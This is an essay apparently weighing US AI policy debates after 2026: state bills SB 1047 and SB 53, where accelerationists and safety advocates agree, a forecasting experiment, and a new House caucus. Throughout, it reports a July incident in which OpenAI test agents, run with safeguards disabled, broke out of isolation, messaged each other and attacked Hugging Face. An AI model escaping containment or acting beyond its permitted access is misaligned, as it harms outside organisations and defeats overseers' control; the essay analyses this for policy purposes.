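The July attack was a much smaller version of the kind of event that the sponsors of SB 1047 had in mind, but it is unclear whether their bill would have prevented it. The table applies the main duties in the vetoed bill and in SB 53 to the attack, assuming that OpenAI's models were over the thresholds in both.

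| Duty | Would it have applied? | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047: no use of a model that poses an unreasonable risk | No, because the bill allowed training and evaluation | None |
| SB 1047: write and follow a safety protocol | Yes | Prevention, if the protocol required secure test environments |
| SB 1047: be able to shut the model down | Yes | A shorter attack, but only once OpenAI knew of it |
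| SB 1047: yearly outside audit from 2026 | Yes, though the auditor might not have finished by July | Possible early warning of weak containment |
| SB 1047: report safety incidents within 72 hours | Probably, if the attack raised the risk of a critical harm | Disclosure |
| SB 53: follow the published framework | Yes | Prevention, if OpenAI had promised secure test environments |
| SB 53: send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Yes | Confidential disclosure |
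| SB 53: report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Doubtful, because nobody was hurt | Disclosure |

SB 1047's strongest rule would not have covered the agents' attack on Hugging Face, because the attack happened during an evaluation. MacCarthy and Beier identify harm from development and testing, before any customer has the model, as the new problem for policymakers. Most of the other duties could have prevented the attack only if OpenAI had written the right precaution into its own documents.

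The precaution was fairly basic. AI Central reports that OpenAI had deliberately disabled safety systems for the test, and quotes the security researcher Dan Guido, who called the attack "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". A rule that developers must securely isolate a model before removing its safeguards would have addressed the cause more directly than anything in SB 1047 or SB 53. Amodei's evaluators would examine training and testing processes as well as finished models, and OpenAI has proposed that California require monitoring during tests, so AI Central goes too far in arguing that the companies' remedies ignore engineering decisions like those behind the attack. But an evaluator might still have missed the flaw that let the agents out.

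So the attack supports the sponsors' fears more than it supports their bill. Ball's warning that early laws would aim at the wrong target also looks more credible than it did, because SB 1047's drafters treated evaluation as the safe stage. Accelerationists can add that waiting worked, because legislators learned of the danger from an attack that did little damage, though that was partly luck. The benefit of waiting is that legislators can use the evidence to write a better law, but Congress had not written one more than four months after OpenAI's disclosure.

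### Did the companies correct themselves?

OpenAI and Anthropic did more after the attack than the law required. OpenAI disclosed the attack, interrupted its training, and in late September announced that it would not release its latest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. Anthropic gave outside evaluators a standing role that no American law required. These decisions cost money and are evidence against the view that a company will never put safety ahead of speed.

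The pauses are weaker evidence that companies can do without regulation. They came after the agents had already attacked other organisations, and OpenAI's critics say the company had missed the warning signs. Nautilus reports that more incidents came to light in the weeks after the September pledges. Zvi finds that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full employee-like access it pledged, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. Outsiders cannot enforce the commitment because it is voluntary.

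Zvi describes a similar problem with a legal requirement. Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. He takes this as proof that a company will give the state one document and use another "for real". There may be innocent reasons for keeping both, such as a legal format that doesn't suit the company's own planning. But if the stricter promises are only in the voluntary policy, Anthropic can drop them without breaking the law.

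Sacks explains the companies' actions better than their admirers or critics do. He thinks they slowed down because customers dislike unpredictable models and because a serious cyberattack could expose them to ruinous legal claims. If he is right, part of what looked like self-correction was a response to the threat of lawsuits. Amodei wants to keep that pressure and says, in a passage that Zvi quotes, that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability. But he doesn't think liability is enough. As Ball had conceded, lawsuits work badly when the damage exceeds what a company owns. The botnet that Amodei fears could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

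## Where do the two sides agree, and where does agreement stop?

Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, said in September 2026 that disclosure, transparency and third-party audits already had support from both the large AI developers and safety advocates, Saxena reports. He thought Congress could move quickly on them. But the large developers do not represent accelerationists, many of whom regard Anthropic as an opponent. People who support "audits" can also mean anything from a voluntary inspection to a condition of release.

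The table below therefore counts a measure as common ground only if named people on both sides support it in comparable terms. Much of the support cited from the safety side comes from the *AI 2027* team. *AI 2027* is a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses human abilities. The team gave its policy views in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, written jointly with two academics who doubt that forecast. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, who counts himself in the safety camp, supplies some of the rest. On the other side, the table cites Dean Ball most often because he, a self-described "regulation sceptic and techno-optimist", has explained in most detail which rules he would accept. His answers date from September 2025, before he joined OpenAI.

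| Measure | Safety advocates | Accelerationists | Common ground? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety frameworks | *AI 2027* authors in Asterisk: developers should have to disclose their safety measures | Ball on 80,000 Hours: the same, plus how they intend a model to behave | Yes |
| Incident reporting | *AI 2027* authors in Asterisk: yes, and the public should learn of incidents quickly | Ball on 80,000 Hours: supports SB 53, which keeps the reports confidential | Yes on reporting, unclear on publication |
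| Whistleblower protection | *AI 2027* authors in Asterisk: strengthen it | Ball on 80,000 Hours: supports it | Yes |
| Biosecurity and cyber defence | Wiblin on 80,000 Hours: physical barriers to infection, fast software patches | Ball on 80,000 Hours: DNA screening, better ventilation, AI-assisted cyber defence | Yes |
| Government capacity to test models | *AI 2027* authors in Asterisk: build it | Sacks, as co-signatory of Trump's AI Action Plan: build it | Yes on capacity, no on compulsory approval |
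| Independent verification | *AI 2027* authors in Asterisk: regular audits during and after training | Ball on 80,000 Hours: private supervisors overseen by government | In principle only |
| Liability | Amodei, as quoted by Zvi: obeying AI laws should not shield a company from lawsuits | Ball's 2025 paper: supervised developers should get some protection from lawsuits | Only that courts have a role |
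| Licensing | Tegmark: approval before sale, as for medicines | Sacks: no "DMV for AI" | No |
| Open-weight models | Wiblin on 80,000 Hours: future models may need restrictions to prevent bioweapons | Ball on 80,000 Hours: full prevention would intrude too far into private life | No, except on cheap safeguards |
| A halt to development | Tegmark: no superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe | Ball on 80,000 Hours: a global pause is "effectively impossible" | No |

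Most of the agreement depends on Ball's views. Sacks blamed Anthropic for a "frenzy" of the kind of state regulation that Ball supported, and Andreessen counts "risk management" among his enemies. The table shows what safety advocates could agree on with an accelerationist who accepts that some rules are needed, but it gives little information about the people who fund the campaign against those rules.

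### Measures that are useful either way

Ball readily accepts measures that would be worth having whether or not AI turns out to be very dangerous. Disclosure is one such measure. It tells the public what companies do about risk, and it makes the companies think harder, because a court may later judge their conduct by what they published. Ball warns that transparency can go too far, but he doesn't think AI is close to that point.

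The two sides agree in most detail on biosecurity. Ball wants several layers of defence, each of which he expects to fail sometimes. For example, someone could get round a rule that firms must screen every DNA sequence longer than 50 nucleotides (the units of DNA) by ordering shorter pieces from several firms and joining them together. He supports screening DNA orders and monitoring for new pathogens, and he would also have AI companies watch for suspicious use of their models, DNA firms check who their customers are, and governments prepare to make vaccines fast. Wiblin adds that masks and walls stop even an engineered virus. Few of these measures would slow AI development, which helps to explain why an accelerationist can support them all.

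Both sides can also support technical safety research. Wiblin argues that people should want to understand how models work internally, whatever they think about the risk of extinction, and Ball agrees. Businesses already hesitate to use agents that outsiders can easily manipulate, so better safety would help sell them. Ball expects society will eventually have to choose between more safety and more acceleration, but he thinks safety engineering is still too primitive for that choice to arise often.

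Sacks, an accelerationist who is much more hostile to regulation, also supports government testing. He and two other officials signed the July 2025 AI Action Plan, which directed the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already work with the centre voluntarily, and the June 2026 draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have given it $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast. Sacks objects to letting officials keep a model off the market because of a bad test result, a power Amodei wants them to have.

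Almost everyone now supports some outside check on developers, but they disagree on whether a developer can refuse it, so there is less agreement on independent verification than Liccardo suggested. Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have both backed outside watchdogs, according to WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026). Ball says he is 65 to 70 per cent happy with the idea of regulatory markets. But his own plan lets developers choose whether to take part and keeps most of the findings private, whereas *AI 2027* calls for regular evaluations of every frontier developer.

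People who want the same duty may still disagree about which government should impose it. At a panel on 1 December 2026, a Republican legislator from Utah, the head of the trade group CCIA and a privacy advocate all said AI needed more oversight (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The legislator, Doug Fiefia, would let the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states. CCIA wants one national standard, so the two seem to disagree less about frontier models than about preemption in general. But Fiefia plans to reintroduce the frontier bill that the White House opposed, so he evidently doesn't intend to wait for Congress.

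### Where agreement stops

Both sides support some liability for AI companies but disagree about how much. Ball calls it a good mechanism for a period in which nobody knows how to regulate AI, Sacks relies on it to make companies careful, and Amodei wants to preserve it. Ball also fears that liability could do to AI what he says it did to vaccines in the 1970s, when lawsuits over side effects drove manufacturers out of the United States. He says this happened even though vaccines did far more good than harm, because a company pays for the injuries it causes but collects only part of the benefit. Safety advocates can answer that no company could pay in full for a catastrophe, which Ball concedes. Both arguments are sound, so a limit on liability makes more sense for everyday harms than for catastrophic ones.

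Wiblin proposed a technical compromise on open-weight models. A developer would train a large model, teach it to refuse questions about bioweapons, and then train a smaller model only on the large one's answers. The smaller model would never learn the dangerous virology, so the developer could safely publish it. Ball agreed that people should look for such solutions, but he doubted that the method would work on large models without weakening them in other ways, and thought it less promising for hacking than for biology. If the method fails, the original disagreement remains. Ball would ask developers to take inexpensive precautions and would accept that a few malicious developers would not take them, while anyone who thinks a single malicious release could start a pandemic has reason to want a ban.

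Ball rejects Yudkowsky's assumptions but says that a global pause follows naturally from them. He thinks that even someone with milder fears of rogue AI would need governments to track the world's computing power and license its use, much as they control uranium. Wiblin replied that a 10 per cent risk justifies plenty of less burdensome measures, such as disclosure, research and using AI systems to monitor one another. Ball accepted all of these but thought they missed the point, since one person could build a rogue AI on purpose and "destroy the world". Wiblin hoped that well-behaved models with more computing power could defeat such an AI.

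A halt is also the measure safety advocates agree on least, since Amodei opposes one. It has supporters in both parties. Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, whom WYSO describes as a key adviser to Trump, both called for restrictions on AI at an event in Washington in September 2026. Neither is an accelerationist, so their alliance is against accelerationists and does not show agreement between the two sides.

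Most of the measures that fail the test have large downsides if the danger is small. People who disagree about the size of the danger will therefore disagree about these measures, even if they understand each other perfectly.

### The forecasting experiment

In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict world events, found that AI specialists were far more afraid of AI than superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions. To find out whether discussion would change their estimates of the risk, the institute brought together 22 people in April and May 2023 for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to discover why they disagree. The eleven participants who were worried about AI were all specialists, and nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* summarises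 the institute's report, "Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk".

The worried group and the sceptics read each other's evidence and argued about it with the help of moderators. The specialists spent a median of 31 hours on this and the superforecasters 80, according to the journalist Dylan Matthews. Both groups then estimated again how likely it was that, by 2100, AI would cause human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovered. The worried group's median estimate fell from 25 per cent to 20 per cent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1 per cent to 0.12 per cent.

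The researchers found little sign that the groups had misunderstood each other, and both groups expected much the same events before 2030. They disagreed about what would happen later and about which side had the burden of proof. The sceptics reasoned from how slowly the world usually changes and wanted strong evidence for an extraordinary claim. The worried group thought past experience was a poor guide because building something more intelligent than people was so new.

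The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best they found was an evaluator such as METR reporting that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They estimated that knowing whether this had happened would narrow the gap of 20 percentage points by only about one point. If those estimates are right, an incident like the attack on Hugging Face would not bring such people much closer together.

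The size of the gap between the two groups' risk estimates matters for policy. If AI would end all deaths as soon as it arrived, delaying it by a year would save lives overall only if the delay cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. The worried group could think the delay worthwhile if it cut their estimate of the risk from 20 per cent to 19. The sceptics put the entire risk at 0.12 per cent, so on the same assumption they could not think a year's delay worthwhile even if it removed the risk completely.

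The groups were much closer on the broader question of whether AI would cause extinction or a severe fall in population or wellbeing within the next thousand years. The sceptics put the chance at 30 per cent and the worried group at 40. Since the sceptics also saw a risk of serious harm, the two groups could in principle agree on institutions that would be useful over a long period.

The experiment is limited because it had only 22 participants, the sceptics were not accelerationists, and nobody was trying to agree on a law. The follow-up has been mainly academic. A peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), appeared in the journal Risk Analysis with a subtitle about "the limits of adversarial collaboration".

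### Eleven points in Asterisk

The Asterisk article was more successful, partly because it began as a search for disagreement. At a two-day workshop in July 2025 at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, people with opposing forecasts tried to identify strong disagreements about the next few years and, to their surprise, could not. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, then wrote a first draft. His co-authors were Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who worked on *AI 2027*, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who wrote the essay *AI as Normal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy gradually, as electricity did.

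Several of the eleven points are predictions. All six authors thought AI would matter at least as much as the internet and would soon beat experts on most existing tests, but might still fail to book a flight reliably even in 2029. On safety, they agreed that nobody has solved alignment, that current AI should not control critical systems such as data centres or nuclear weapons, and that it would be dangerous for a company to improve its AI very rapidly in secret. They also wanted compulsory disclosure, independent audits and stronger protection for whistleblowers.

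Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor about when and how AI might match the best humans at almost everything. Kokotajlo's median date was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years, because AI would have to learn from slow experience in the real world. The other three think automated research could overcome that obstacle. They also expect that unless researchers solve alignment first, other methods of controlling a superhuman AI would fail. Narayanan and Kapoor trust those methods more.

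Some of these differences affect policy. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project team that wrote *AI 2027*, argues against setting "speculative" risks apart as a low priority and against failing to prepare for risks that are still some way off. Ball and Wiblin had a similar argument about timing. Narayanan and Kapoor devoted a section of a later guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, to why a middle ground is hard to find.

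Events may also end the agreement. All six authors believed that automating parts of AI research would speed up progress, but not dramatically until AI could do virtually everything people can. Amodei said in September 2026 that such automation had already sped up progress drastically. If he is right, the view they shared about the near future was wrong.

The Asterisk article does not count as agreement between the two sides under the table's test, because Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptical about how fast AI will advance rather than eager to speed it up. It does show that someone can want audits and disclosure without expecting superintelligence soon, which weakens the charge that such rules make sense only to people who expect catastrophe.

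### Do the two sides resemble each other?

Ball thinks accelerationists and safety advocates have more in common with each other than with most forces in American politics. Both can imagine radical technological change and, in some sense, want it. His main evidence is the 2024 Progress Conference, which the Roots of Progress Institute ran at Lighthaven, a Berkeley venue with close ties to the safety movement. He attended and later wrote about how far the two sides converged there.

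Ball calls the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru "toxic", but he says she has a point when she treats transhumanism, effective altruism and several related movements as a single bundle of ideas. Wiblin has met people who wrongly imagine that Yudkowsky and Altman are close friends, but who have noticed a shared outlook that insiders may miss. He observes that even people who oppose superintelligence tend to assume somebody will eventually build it, which many outsiders don't.

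The Curve, another conference in Berkeley, is better evidence that such meetings can produce something. Carlini based the draft of the Asterisk article partly on conversations there. But people who attend a conference with their opponents already think those opponents are worth talking to, and any goodwill the conference created did not extend to the White House. Jack Clark gave his speech about "appropriate fear" at The Curve in October 2025, and days later Sacks, a White House adviser, called it fear-mongering.

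People who share a culture can also disagree about policy. Altman and Yudkowsky may picture a similar future, but Altman runs a company that is trying to build superintelligence and Yudkowsky wants to shut such companies down. Ball admits that he opposes many of his fellow podcast guests in policy fights. People who share most of their assumptions can argue more clearly, as in the interview with Wiblin, but clearer arguments did not change the forecasters' views much.

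A more serious worry is that the two sides might reach a deal that hurts people outside it. Ball says he wants federal preemption mainly to stop states from protecting professions against AI, and much less because of laws like SB 53. Safety advocates could therefore give him what he wants and lose little themselves, by keeping the frontier rules and giving up protections for therapists or teachers. Leicht's bargain had a similar weakness. Some of those protections may be bad for patients and pupils, as Ball believes, but the people who would lose them should have a say.

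Ball expects the two camps to stop dominating the debate. He predicts that as more people realise how large the changes may be, newcomers will ask both camps, "What on Earth have you people been up to?" He fears the debate will become cruder and more hostile. It would also include many of the people who have to live with the results, and the votes against data centres in November 2026 suggest that this wider debate has already begun.

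### The House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus

Members of Congress have also started to look for agreement. On 15 September 2026, ten House members from both parties, including Obernolte and Trahan, urged their leaders to "immediately take up legislation" on AI oversight, security and transparency, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards* reports that they cited an outside review of the attack on Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 had joined the attack. The ten members concluded that Congress could not rely on companies to choose which incidents to make public.

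Don Beyer, the Virginia Democrat who led that effort, helped found the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus on 19 November. He chairs it with George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. In its launch statement, *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, 2026), the caucus promises to develop and endorse bills, brief members after serious incidents, put congressional offices in touch with experts, raise public awareness and help shape federal policy. The caucus began with 29 members. In March, Beyer had guessed that perhaps 25 House members followed AI policy seriously, according to MeriTalk's *Beyer Says Lawmakers Are Behind on AI Policy, Calls for Bipartisan Action*.

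Smalley (2026) observes in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* that seven of the caucus's 26 founding members are Republicans, a notable number given the White House's opposition to regulation. With Moran, that makes eight of 29. But bipartisan agreement doesn't mean that safety advocates and accelerationists agree. The founders wrote about the dangers of misuse and loss of control much as safety advocates do, and the launch statement quotes nobody who doubts those dangers.

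The members also disagree about most of the measures that failed the test in the table. Greg Casar wants to pause advanced AI development, while Whitesides calls the choice between doing nothing and banning AI "a false choice". Zoe Lofgren opposed SB 1047 as premature. Obernolte put an override of state rules into the FRONTIER Act, while Beyer said in March that until Congress had a real framework, it was "irresponsible not to let the states try". Gold (2026) reports in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that senators in bipartisan talks had already run into a similar disagreement over how far a safety bill should go.

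A caucus cannot send a bill to the floor, and committee chairs guard that power. Lau and colleagues cite a report that some incoming chairs were lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their own authority. The caucus threatens the chairs less than such a panel would, and it lets members outside those committees take part. It can organise briefings without settling its members' differences, but it will struggle to endorse a federal bill on frontier models without choosing between Obernolte's position on state law and Beyer's.
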